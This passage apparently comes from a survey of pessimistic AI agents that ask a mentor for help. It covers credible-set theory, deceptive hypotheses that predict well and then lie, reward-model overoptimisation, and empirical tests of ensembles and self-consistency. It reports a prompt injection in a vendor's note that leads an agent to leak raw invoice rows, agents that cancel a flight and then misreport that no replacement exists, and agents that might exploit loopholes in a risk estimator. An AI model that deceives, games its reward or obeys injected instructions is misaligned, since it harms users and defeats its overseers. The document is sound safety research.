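These queries eventually stop, because each positive reward refutes the model that predicted ruin at that step, and for a fixed β only finitely many such models ever have enough weight to matter. Models that predict bad outcomes from untried actions can stay in the credible set forever without forcing a query.

### How slowly confidence can grow

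"Eventually" can be a very long time, because some distant dates have short descriptions. The number 10^(10^10) takes a few characters to write, so "the heater works until day 10^(10^10) and then fails for good" is a short program. A million days without a failure don't change that program's weight relative to a model in which the heater never fails.

The largest number that a program of k bits can print grows faster than any computable function of k. So if k is the length of the shortest program that prints a date later than day t, k grows more slowly with t than any computable function that tends to infinity. After t days without a failure, the machine still assigns a probability at least on the order of 2^−k to the heater eventually failing. Its confidence that the heater will last forever therefore grows extremely slowly, as Ebtekar and Cohen describe.

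The limit on false alarms, for example, avoids this problem by covering only predictions about the near future. If negative rewards never occur, the probabilities that the agent assigns to getting one at the next step add up to at most ln(1/w(μ)) in expectation over its whole life. For a reward s steps ahead, the limit is s times as large.

In a 1,000-bit world, the agent can therefore assign more than 1% probability to a negative reward at the next step on no more than about 69,300 steps on average. At one step per second, those steps add up to 19 hours. For a negative reward one hour ahead, the limit is about eight years. The same limits hold for any other event that never happens in the true environment.

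This helps an agent that averages over its models, because discounting makes the near future most of what matters. It helps the pessimistic agent less, because a model in its credible set has the same effect no matter how small its weight is.

Cohen also suggests being pessimistic about only some questions. Designers with examples of truths and lies could train an agent to assume the worst about "Am I telling a lie right now?" and to weigh all other possibilities by their probability, including far-fetched ones such as God hating people who take ferries on Tuesdays. This would remove most of the pointless queries to the mentor. But the designers would then have to specify which dangers matter, and the precedent theorem was attractive because it covers dangers that nobody has described.

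### A world that contains the machine

All the results about performance assume realizability, which is hard for a real machine to satisfy because the machine is part of the world it has to predict. The greenhouse machine's computer gives off more heat when it does more planning. To predict the temperature exactly, a world model would have to reproduce that planning, including the machine's runs of that same model and all the others. Unless there is a shortcut, this takes longer than the planning itself, so no class the machine can run contains an exactly correct model.

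If the true model is not in the class, it has no weight, and the formula in the precedent theorem divides by zero. The counting argument still works because it requires only that the rival models be in the class. The pessimistic agent can therefore keep its protection against unprecedented events, as the Golden Handcuffs agent does, but only for events that appear in its record of actions and observations.

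The performance results do fail. If the computer's heat makes model A fit better on some nights and model B on others, the more probable model may keep changing forever, and their predictions may never converge to the truth. The machine may keep asking the gardener, or may stop while the gardener would still do better. The bound of ln(1/w(μ)) on total error becomes infinite, and so does the bound on the Golden Handcuffs agent's safety queries.

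The cautious imitator loses its safety guarantee too. Suppose the gardener never leaves the fuel valve open, but every model of her assigns a probability of at least one in a thousand to her doing so. The lowest credible probability is then also at least one in a thousand, and the machine may leave the valve open about once in every thousand occasions.

Cohen gives two answers in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. An imitator has to model only its mentor, so designers can make it bigger than the mentor. For an agent that has to model the world, he proposes a model of "the actual world outside the computer, given that the computer's walls don't break". If the walls hold, this model predicts everything the agent observes as accurately as a model of the whole world would, without including the agent.

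The second answer works as long as the computer affects the world only through the actions it chooses. But its heat also affects the world, even with the walls intact, and isn't one of those actions. A model could treat the heat as noise, but it would then be only approximately right, and the proofs require an exact model.

### Hypotheses that leave some things open

In infra-Bayesianism, an approach Kosoy has developed, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent plans for the worst distribution in the set. For example, one hypothesis might be that the heater keeps the greenhouse at 4 °C or above and the computer adds between zero and two degrees, in any pattern. If the plants survive at any temperature from 3 °C to 30 °C, keeping the vent shut on a freezing night is safe under every pattern.

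This hypothesis can be true even if no program the machine can run predicts the temperature exactly. In the discussion of Cohen's post, Kosoy says the aim is a hypothesis that models only the parts of reality that fit within the available computing resources. A partial description may also be much shorter than a full one, which would raise its prior weight. But it has to be specific enough to be useful, because if it allowed the computer to add anything up to fifty degrees, the machine would have no safe option and would have to ask.

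Kosoy said at the time that some details still needed work and that she could not yet specify the right prior over such hypotheses. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also took part, was "fairly uncertain" whether the approach would work.

Engineers have older methods for planning with sets of probabilities. In 2005, Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed how to choose the policy with the best worst case when each transition probability may be wrong by some margin. Cohen and Hutter object that these methods need approximately correct probabilities for every state, and estimating them for the states in which the plants die would require letting the plants die.

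Economists use a similar rule that judges a choice by its worst expected result over several priors. Ebtekar and Cohen prefer a single universal prior, but they mention a version of their agent that uses imprecise probabilities. Some programs in their hypothesis class stop making predictions, so their probabilities add up to less than 1. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to mild weather and 0.3 to frost, both with a reward of 0.5 from then on, the remaining 0.1 is not assigned to any outcome. The agent can treat this missing probability as a reward of −L forever. With L = 100, the model's prediction is 0.45 − 10 = −9.55, far below the −1 at which a mentor takes over. Missing probability then gives the agent a reason to ask the mentor, but this doesn't help when a model assigns high probability to the wrong outcome.

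### Hypotheses that deceive

A prior over all programs also gives weight to programs that simulate intelligent beings. In the same discussion, Shah gives the example of a model that simulates an alien civilisation whose members realise that they are in a simulation. They predict well, so Bayesian updating raises the model's weight, and then make a false prediction when it serves their aims. Such a program could be short, because the laws of a simple universe may take few bits to specify and its inhabitants can work out the rest. The general problem, which researchers call inner alignment, is that a process that selects models for good predictions may select one with goals of its own.

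Cohen's defence is that the imitator asks the gardener when credible models disagree. Suppose she is deterministic and the true model of her is in the credible set. If a deceptive model makes a false prediction, it disagrees completely with the true model, so the imitator asks, and her answer refutes the deceptive model. Each deceptive model therefore gets only one attempt, and the debate was mainly about how many attempts there would be in total.

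Christiano described a bad case with four decisions and four hypotheses, one of which is right. On each of the first three decisions, a different wrong hypothesis disagrees with the other three hypotheses. On the fourth, all the wrong hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action and the right one disagrees. Every decision initially has the same three-to-one split, so the agent can't tell which decision is dangerous and has to ask the mentor each time. Cohen pointed out that earlier answers would eliminate some hypotheses, but agreed with the conclusion.

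With N equally likely hypotheses, the true mentor model has weight w = 1/N and the agent needs about N queries, so the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano thought that w for a real person was probably below 2^(−10^14), which would give 1/w more than about 30 trillion digits.

Cohen replied that learning would be faster at first. If the first observation is a paragraph of text, at least half of the models that start with more weight than the truth will have predicted something else. As long as at least half keep predicting wrongly, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The slow phase begins when all the leading models can predict correctly and the only remaining errors are deliberate. From then on, the number of queries depends on the ratio of the deceptive models' weight to the true model's weight.

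Kosoy sketched an algorithm that makes this precise for two actions and deterministic hypotheses. Designers assume that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and that the deceptive ones together have at most ε. They discard every hypothesis with a weight below δ. The agent adds up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that support each action. It takes the action with more weight if the lead is more than ε or if no remaining hypothesis supports the other action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

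A lead of more than ε is safe to follow because the deceptive hypotheses have too little weight to produce it. While the surviving weight is well above ε, each query removes about half of it, so it falls to around ε after about log(1/ε) queries. After that, each query removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more, so at most about ε/δ more queries are needed. With ε = 2^−20 and δ = 2^−30, the total is around 1,044 queries. Christiano agreed that this settled the question for deterministic mentors, and expected something like (ε/δ)² queries for mentors who act partly at random.

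### How common deceivers are

The number of queries then depends on ε/δ. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that this ratio is 2^100 or more, which would mean over 10^30 queries. If an accurate model takes a trillion bits, a deceptive one needs to be only one part in ten billion shorter to save 100 bits. Adding useless bits to that deceptive model would then produce around 2^100 others that are still shorter than the true one.

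Cohen expected the truthful model to be the shorter one. A deceptive model has to work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it, so the part that works out the truth should be a shorter program by itself. Christiano answered that this part can be longer than the whole program, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it, and an accurate model of a person might be much longer than the reasoning that discovers it. He added that if Cohen were right, designers could use the shortest model and would need no further defence.

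They also disagreed about timing. The number of queries reaches its maximum only if the deceivers err at different moments. Cohen argued that no deceiver has a reason to help spread out the errors, because using up the mentor's patience would benefit only later deceivers. If many deceivers choose the same valuable moment, one query removes them all.

Christiano replied that if the mentor will answer only a billion queries and there are two billion competent deceivers, some of the two billion best opportunities to deceive must have at most a 50% chance of a query, and a competent deceiver would find one. Cohen answered that the agent doesn't have to guess these moments in advance, because the deceivers commit themselves first and the disagreement causes the query. This holds as long as the mentor keeps answering, so he would limit the share of steps that need a query, not the total number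 of queries.

Evan Hubinger asked whether deceptive models could all predict perfectly until the true model had dropped out of the credible set, and only then err together. Cohen answered that good predictions by other models can't be expected to push the true model out, because the reciprocal of its weight doesn't rise on average. The true model very probably stays in the set if α is small enough, but it may soon drop out if α is too large. To be small enough, α has to be well below the true model's weight, which nobody knows how to estimate.

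Changing the prior might reduce ε/δ. A deceptive model may need fewer bits than an honest one to specify which part of its universe the agent is observing, because the inhabitants of that universe can guess which observations are worth manipulating. Kosoy suggested a prior that gives every hypothesis a generous allowance of bits for this part of the description, so that shortening it gives a deceptive model no advantage. Christiano worried that a prior has many such weak points and that an attacker needs to exploit only one. Kosoy replied that most flaws in a prior would favour honest and deceptive models about equally.

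*Safety cases for Pessimism* examines the same ratio by considering how much pessimism is enough to include one honest model. Cohen uses a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed in 2021, in which designers want an AI system to report whether a diamond is still in its place. People label videos of the diamond, and training finds a "reporter" that matches their labels. The labels fit a reporter that outputs what the system knows, but they also fit one that outputs what a person watching the video would believe and so will miss a clever theft. If the designers keep several plausible reporters and raise the alarm when any of them reports the diamond gone, only one of them needs to be honest.

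Suppose there is one honest reporter and one dishonest one. If the honest reporter takes ten more bits than the dishonest one, its weight is about 1/1,025, and a β of 0.9991 is sure to include it. If it takes 100 more bits, β has to be within about 10^−30 of 1. If it is the shorter of the two, any β will do. Cohen observes that many attempts at the problem fail to rule out dishonest reporters but do force them to be more complex, so less pessimism is required.

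He also argues that an agent with too much pessimism is useless instead of catastrophic. That is true of the agent, but its owners may then lower β until it becomes useful, and they would have no measurement for deciding when to stop.

### The cost of computing it

No computer can calculate the universal prior, because no program can tell in general which programs will keep making predictions and which will stall. For similar reasons, no program can always decide whether the Golden Handcuffs agent's safety trigger applies.

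A limit on running time removes this obstacle. Cohen and colleagues point out that their imitator becomes computable if its mentor models are programs that run in time proportional to the length of the history. The limit also excludes some deceptive models, because simulating a whole civilisation is slow, but Kosoy expects the dangerous ones to be efficient. It may also exclude the true model and the rivals for events that are hard to recognise.

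A computable method can still take too long to run. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need 40,000 years to test them all. There are about 10^301 programs of 1,000 bits.

Randomness makes the search even longer. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm can't accept a model while an unchecked one might have a higher posterior weight. Suppose the true model takes 1,000 bits, giving it a prior weight of 2^−1000, and the machine has observed 1,000 events as unpredictable as coin tosses. Even the true model gave that sequence a probability of only 2^−1000, so its prior weight times that probability is 2^−2000. An unchecked program might contain the whole sequence and so have predicted it perfectly. The algorithm therefore has to check all programs of up to about 2,000 bits. There may be 10^602 of them, and each further toss doubles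 the number.

Practical learning methods avoid such a search by improving a single model step by step. Christiano expected efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time. If so, a method that has to compare ε/δ hypotheses would need ε/δ times as much computation. Kosoy thought an efficient algorithm could consider several, since a successful deceiver must itself keep track of both the truth and the lie.

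Hubinger thought most of the danger came from the ways ordinary training differs from Bayesian updating. Training tends to find something like the single most probable model, without error bounds or a list of the next most probable ones. Kosoy proposed training many networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way are likely to behave alike, so they might all make the same mistake.

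Cohen suggests searching directly for the most damaging model. An adversary learns a world model that gives the agent as little reward as possible, subject to predicting past observations and rewards almost as well as the best model available. The agent then trains inside the adversary's model. The less accurate that model is allowed to be, the more pessimistic the agent becomes.

An adversary replaces an enormous list of models with one model at a time, but the proofs rely on the list. They show that the credible set contains a rival model for the unprecedented event, and the adversary offers protection only if it finds that model. If its search never produces a model in which opening the vent kills the plants, the machine may open the vent without asking. In the online introduction to Cohen and Hutter's paper, Cohen writes that researchers may never find a practical approximation that keeps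 the safety results, which is one of his main reasons for "pessimism about pessimism".

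## Approximations that have been built and tested

Researchers who build working systems have to replace the credible set with an approximation that a computer can handle. Some use a list of hypotheses short enough to check in full. Others train several neural networks on the same data, and others compare repeated answers from one language model.

### A guardrail on each action

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues put the caution in a guardrail separate from the agent. Any system may propose an action. The guardrail estimates the probability that the action causes harm, treated as a yes-or-no event, and rejects the action if the estimate is above a fixed limit.

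The guardrail builds its credible set by the same rule as the cautious imitator, so a smaller α lets in less probable world models. The estimate is the highest probability of harm that any model in the set predicts. Let μ be the true world model and w(μ) its prior weight. If α is less than δ × w(μ), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every proposed action,

probability of harm under μ ≤ highest probability of harm under any model in the credible set.

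The true model stays in the set with that probability, by the martingale argument behind Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem. As long as it does, the highest estimate in the set can't be lower than the true model's.

In the three-model greenhouse, suppose that only model C, with a weight of 0.02, predicts harm from opening the vent. With α = 0.01, C is in the set, the estimated probability of harm is 100%, and the guardrail rejects the action. A guardrail with a 5% limit that averaged over the models would estimate 2% and allow the action.

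Bengio and colleagues tested this in a game with ten options, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determines which features earn reward, and an option's reward is the number of those features it has plus random noise. If the reward exceeds a certain level, an explosion ends the episode. Seeking reward can therefore conflict with safety, as seeking profit can for a company. There are only 1,024 possible lists, so a computer can calculate the exact posterior.

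The results, from 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps per setting, show a steep trade-off between reward and safety. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes better and sometimes worse on both reward and deaths.

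The theorem gives a useful guarantee only when α is very small, which is the cautious setting. Each list starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 1,024α. A 99% guarantee needs an α of about 0.00001, and above about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. With a large α, the estimate was still at or above the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. The estimate was usually too low for actions with a true risk of one half.

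Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. Even a guardrail that used the true model allowed many deaths when its limit was 10%, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each leave only a 7% chance of survival.

This guardrail had no mentor to defer to, and the episode ended when it rejected every option. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could limit the guardrail's overcaution.

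### Neural networks in place of hypotheses

Most problems have too many hypotheses to list. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) used an ensemble of about 2,000 neural networks instead of a list. The networks learned to predict rewards from the same data, but each started from different random values and saw the data in a different order. Such networks usually agree on familiar inputs and disagree more on unfamiliar ones.

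The algorithm repeatedly draws N networks at random, keeps the k that predict the lowest rewards for the current policy, and adjusts the policy to raise its average predicted reward across those k. Setting k = 1 and N = 20 is close to planning for the worst case, while setting both to 10 amounts to averaging over all the networks drawn.

In the first test, the agent saw handwritten digits and received a reward of 1 for naming the digit correctly and 0 for a wrong answer. It could also choose "help", which always gave a reward of 0.25. After training the agent, the researchers showed it pictures of clothes and letters. An agent that relied on a single network chose help for less than 2% of the clothes. The 1-of-20 agent chose it for 29% when it planned for the whole collection at once, and for 89% when it planned for each picture separately. For letters, planning separately raised the rate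 to 68%. The 1-of-20 agent still chose help for less than 2% of familiar digits.

Letters that the 1-of-20 agent didn't ask about, such as "o" and "s", usually resembled digits. The networks had all learned the same shapes, so they tended to agree on these letters.

The agent also had to learn that asking for help was safe. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1% of the digits, more pessimism didn't produce more requests for help, because the networks hadn't learned that asking gave a small, steady reward. Designers of the theoretical agents write the query rule in advance, whereas in this experiment asking for help is just another action and no mentor demonstrates anything.

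A second test used a simple driving game. During training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, and hitting one reduced the agent's reward. When the researchers put obstacles on the road, the averaging agents almost always drove at full speed, as they had learned to do in training. The pessimistic agents drove more slowly, hit obstacles less often and hit them at lower speeds. This worked because some of the networks predicted a penalty for hitting obstacles on the road as well as beside it. If a danger resembled nothing in the training data, every network might fail to predict a penalty.

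### Reward models that share a mistake

The same idea had already appeared in the training of language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict how people would rate a response, then train the language model to score well on it. Eventually the responses get worse even though the score keeps rising, a problem called overoptimisation.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They scored each response by the lowest of the five predictions, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. A much larger reward model stood in for people's true preferences, and in some experiments they mislabelled a quarter of the training data to imitate human disagreement.

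When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation. The final responses scored up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the two rules reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small penalty for departing from the original model. A single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

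Using the lowest score protects the system unless all five models overrate the same bad response. Coste and colleagues' models all started from the same pretrained language model, which makes a shared mistake more likely. Hubinger had raised the same objection to Kosoy's proposal to check whether many networks agree.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than those whose members differed only in their final training, and that both worked better than a single model. But neither kind eliminated the exploitation of errors, because in some cases every member had a similar pattern of error.

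Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, so researchers later looked for methods that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one shared network with a separate final layer for each reward model, and again takes the lowest score. This saves memory, but the members then share almost all their possible sources of error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that adding members doesn't solve this problem, because if the average reward model is biased, a larger ensemble converges on the policy that suits the biased reward.

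### When to ask in changed conditions

Other experiments give the agent a mentor to ask, though the mentor is usually a second program. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test, and the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. The mentor was a program trained on the test levels.

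The researchers tried five measures of how unsure the agent was about its next action, and a detector that measures how unusual an observation is, using either the raw image or the agent's internal features. The agent asked for help whenever the measure passed a threshold. With every method, the agent collected more coins than it did without help. But asking at random worked better than all five uncertainty measures, and about as well as the best detector.

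The agent usually asked the mentor for help after it had reached the wall and found no coin there, and rarely when it passed the coin, because its uncertainty rose too late. Random queries were spread over the whole level, so the mentor often took over before the mistake.

To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two query rules directly on the test levels, which a designer normally couldn't do. With a rule based on the screen image, the agent asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. With a rule based only on the agent's internal features, it asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. This second rule had learned to trigger requests near ledges. This suggests that the agent's features didn't represent the coin, since the agent had never needed to detect it. If so, no measure of disagreement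 based on those features could have revealed the problem.

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments, including mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. They call the benchmark YRC-Bench, for "yield and request control". The agent has no access to its mentor during training, so the designers must choose the threshold for asking without seeing the test conditions. The researchers simulated those conditions by letting a half-trained copy of the agent ask the fully trained agent for help.

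One study compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 query rules. No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random, at a rate chosen in rehearsal, was among the strongest methods. Rehearsing with perfect information about the test usually made little difference. Searching a wider range of query rules, with access to the test environment, brought large gains in ten environments. Relying on simple uncertainty thresholds therefore limited performance more than the choice of threshold did.

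Danesh and colleagues found that a detector of unusual observations did worse than measures of the agent's own uncertainty in ten environments. This matters for Plaut and colleagues' distance rule, which assumes that the agent can accurately measure how far a situation is from familiar ones. Danesh and colleagues also applied a fixed penalty to each query and used simulated mentors, which may lack the variability and biases of people.

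### Language models that disagree with themselves

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Designers can use disagreement among these answers to decide when the model should ask or abstain. In a related method, *ReDAct* (2026), a small model proposes each action, and a larger model takes over when the small one's uncertainty passes a threshold.

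In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required them to search several documents. Disagreement between the runs predicted failure moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure ranks as more uncertain than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows what happens if a model answers only when three runs agree.

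| Model | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy when three runs agree | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Even for the first three models, about one in eight unanimous answers was marked wrong, although each model would have abstained on roughly 40% or more of the questions. Some of these answers were correct names that the scoring rejected because they were in an unexpected form. In the rest, the model kept making the same mistake.

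Taking more samples doesn't necessarily help. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers, with 50 samples per question. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer in those cases was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate, so agreement among its samples was a worse guide to whether an answer was right. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and these error rates may not apply to newer ones. But newer models could have the same problem, because training can make a model repeat an answer more often without making the answer more likely to be right.

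Agents that take many steps may also lack a useful measure of confidence until they finish. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked research agents for their confidence at each step. At the end, this confidence distinguished failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through, no measure they tried exceeded 0.60. The agents often switched to another line of search, so early doubts concerned plans they later dropped. The researchers recommend starting again when the final confidence is low. That suits a web search, but restarting a greenhouse machine won't save plants that have already frozen.

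Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested whether agents abstain when they should. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differed in one detail, such as a missing instruction or conflicting records, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other. Of 17 models available by May 2026, the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models were below 50%. Some agents cancelled a customer's flight before checking for a replacement, then reported that there wasn't one. Models that were better at the tasks themselves weren't reliably better at abstaining.

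In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a similar problem when planning a robot's actions. When an instruction could refer to several objects, the model often picked one instead of asking which one the user meant. A query rule based on disagreement might catch such cases if the model picked a different object each time, but not if it always picked the same one.

A system that detects an error can still fail to correct it. In *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026), a small model answered reworded versions of each prompt and compared the answers. This distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. Yet every episode ended as it would have with a single answer, and the method used more than four times as many model calls. When the method triggers a retry, the same model supplies the new answer and may fail again.

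Sethi gives a formula for the gain. Let g be the share of tasks on which the system intervenes, e the share of those that would have gone wrong, r the share of these errors that the intervention fixes, and h the share of good results that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

g × (e × r − (1 − e) × h).

A mentor can make r much higher than another sample from the same model would. Suppose the agent asks on 10% of tasks, half of which would have gone wrong, and the mentor fixes 90% of the errors and spoils 5% of the good results. Accuracy rises by about four percentage points. But if the agent's samples agree on most of its errors, it never asks about those errors, so even a perfect mentor can't fix them.

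### How much agreement is worth

Using several different models instead of one should make shared mistakes rarer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims with probabilities p and q, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both are wrong is

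pq + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

Suppose two models each misclassify an action as safe 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both make this error 1% of the time. This rises to 5.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10% if the correlation is 1, in which case the second model adds nothing.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models and found that, judged by their written answers, pairs of models accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity reduced this to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers. Pairing models from different developers lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier, but reduced the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the rate of shared errors rose slightly.

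In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three leading models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in typical groups of people. Averaging three equally accurate forecasters removes only about 15% of the variance of their errors at that correlation, compared with 53% at a correlation of 0.2. Correlations may also rise as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes.

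Whether the agent follows a majority or waits for unanimity affects how often it is wrong and how often it asks its mentor. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4%, so an agent that answered only when all 15 agreed would have been wrong on at most 1.6% of all questions. It would have asked its mentor on at least 14%, because the majority was wrong but at least one model was right on that many questions.

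This supports the theory's cautious rules, which let a single dissenting hypothesis stop an action. But legal exam questions have known answers, and many models had learned them. For a danger that nobody has yet encountered, there may be no dissenting hypothesis.

A true credible set contains every hypothesis in the class with enough posterior weight, including those that differ only over an action nobody has tried. If they all agree that the action is safe, any hypothesis that disagrees is improbable given the data. An ensemble contains only the networks that training happened to produce, so their agreement doesn't show that the alternatives are improbable. For example, five networks trained on a gardener's log might all predict that opening the vent on a freezing night would merely dry the air, because nothing in the log led them to learn model C.

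### Which guarantees carry over

The highest estimate in an ensemble is still an upper bound on the risk of harm if at least one network doesn't underestimate that risk. The martingale argument gives the probability that this condition holds for a true credible set, but it doesn't apply to an ensemble, because the networks have no posterior weights and none of them is likely to be exactly right. Bengio and colleagues list such approximation errors as an open problem, and warn that the agent proposing the actions might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

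Other guarantees still hold, but they don't establish that the models or their answers are correct. Mohammedalamen and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches the best policy for the k worst of N networks. The proof assumes that the agent knows how the world responds to its actions and is unsure only about rewards, but it doesn't require any of the networks to be right. Mehta proves that agreement among a few runs is close to the agreement among infinitely many, though the runs could agree on a wrong answer. With three runs and 95% confidence, the margin is 78 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful.

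A bound on queries could also apply if designers froze the networks and treated them as the whole hypothesis class. With 2,000 networks and no noise, eliminating the wrong ones would take at most 1,999 queries. But the bound holds only if one of the networks is right about everything the agent will ever encounter.

The guarantees against unprecedented events are the hardest to keep, because they depend on rival models that fit all the data and predict disaster. Ebtekar and Cohen describe a variant of their agent that calls a mentor when a permanent reward of −L is likely in the near future. One could train a neural network to estimate that probability, but the agent's history contains no examples of such a reward. Ordinary training would therefore teach the network to predict a probability near zero, even in new and dangerous situations where the estimate would rise in the exact theory.

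## What the mentor must be able to do

Every harm bound in this literature depends on the mentor. Some bounds cover only the harm the agent causes by its own choice, and others compare the total harm with what the mentor would have caused alone. No theorem protects against a mentor who causes serious harm when the agent asks for help.

### What each guarantee assumes

| Agent | What its harm bound requires of the mentor | What her choices may depend on |
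|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | She never causes the disaster herself | The whole history |
| Golden Handcuffs agent | No mentor ever causes the disaster | The whole history |
| Cautious imitator | The disaster would be very unlikely if she made every choice | The whole history, but not who chose the earlier actions |
| Kosoy's agent | In every state, she avoids lasting losses and has some chance of taking a best action | The current state |
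| Plaut and colleagues' agent | Her policy belongs to a simple, known class | The current state |

The last column shows what a "fixed policy" allows. If the gardener's choices may depend on the whole history, she can learn from a bad winter and still follow a fixed policy. In Kosoy's setting, she must choose each action with the same probability whenever a state recurs, and Plaut and colleagues require her to take exactly the same action.

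A gardener who gets tired of being asked is harder to cover with a guarantee, because her choices then depend on how often the machine has asked. Cohen and colleagues' imitator records its queries in the history, so its limit on queries still holds as long as one of its models describes how she tires. Its bound on rare events doesn't hold, because that bound requires fairness.

### One safe action or every dangerous one

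A mentor needs more knowledge to veto an agent's proposed actions than to choose actions for it. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor might never cause a particular disaster by accident because the steps leading to it are too complicated, yet fail to recognise those steps when an agent takes them. For example, a gardener who would never think of making twelve particular changes to a boiler's settings may not see that together they will burst the boiler.

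All five agents in the table ask the mentor to choose an action. She needs to know a safe one for the current situation, but she doesn't have to judge the agent's ideas. Ebtekar and Cohen contrast this with a 2018 method by Saunders and others, in which a human overseer blocks catastrophic actions until a program trained on her decisions can take over.

Many current agents give people the harder job of approving actions the agent proposes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) describes an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead it to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine. The request is forbidden only because of what the agent did several steps earlier, and the person who approves it lets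 the raw rows reach the auditor.

### Taking over halfway

Choosing the action herself wouldn't fully protect the mentor in this example. If she took over just before the email went out, she might attach the same file, because she didn't see how the agent had made it.

A gardener's good record shows how she acts in situations she got into herself, but the harm bounds require more. Kosoy's conditions apply in every state, including those only the agent would reach. The bounds for the pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs require that she never cause the disaster, whatever has happened before the agent defers to her.

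Mentors who are each safe alone may be unsafe together. Suppose one gardener protects a greenhouse from frost with a gas heater and keeps the vents open to let out the fumes, while another seals the vents and uses an electric heater. If the second takes over halfway through the night, the gas heater may end up running with the vents sealed.

The Golden Handcuffs safety trigger makes this more likely, because it hands over control one step at a time and lets any mentor take that step. Once the predicted value rises above −1, the agent takes back control, even if the gardener is halfway through a rescue. Cohen and colleagues mention experiments by Hoque and others in which the imitator starts querying a person when its estimated error passes one threshold and stops only when the error falls below a lower one. The person answers more queries in total but is interrupted less often.

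Plaut and colleagues' theorem limits how unfamiliar the situation can be when the mentor takes over. Their proof bounds how far the agent's chance of being in any given set of states at a given step can differ from the mentor's. In the earlier one-thermometer example, the difference is at most about 1.6 percentage points, so if the gardener alone would almost never face a half-frozen greenhouse, the machine will seldom leave her with one.

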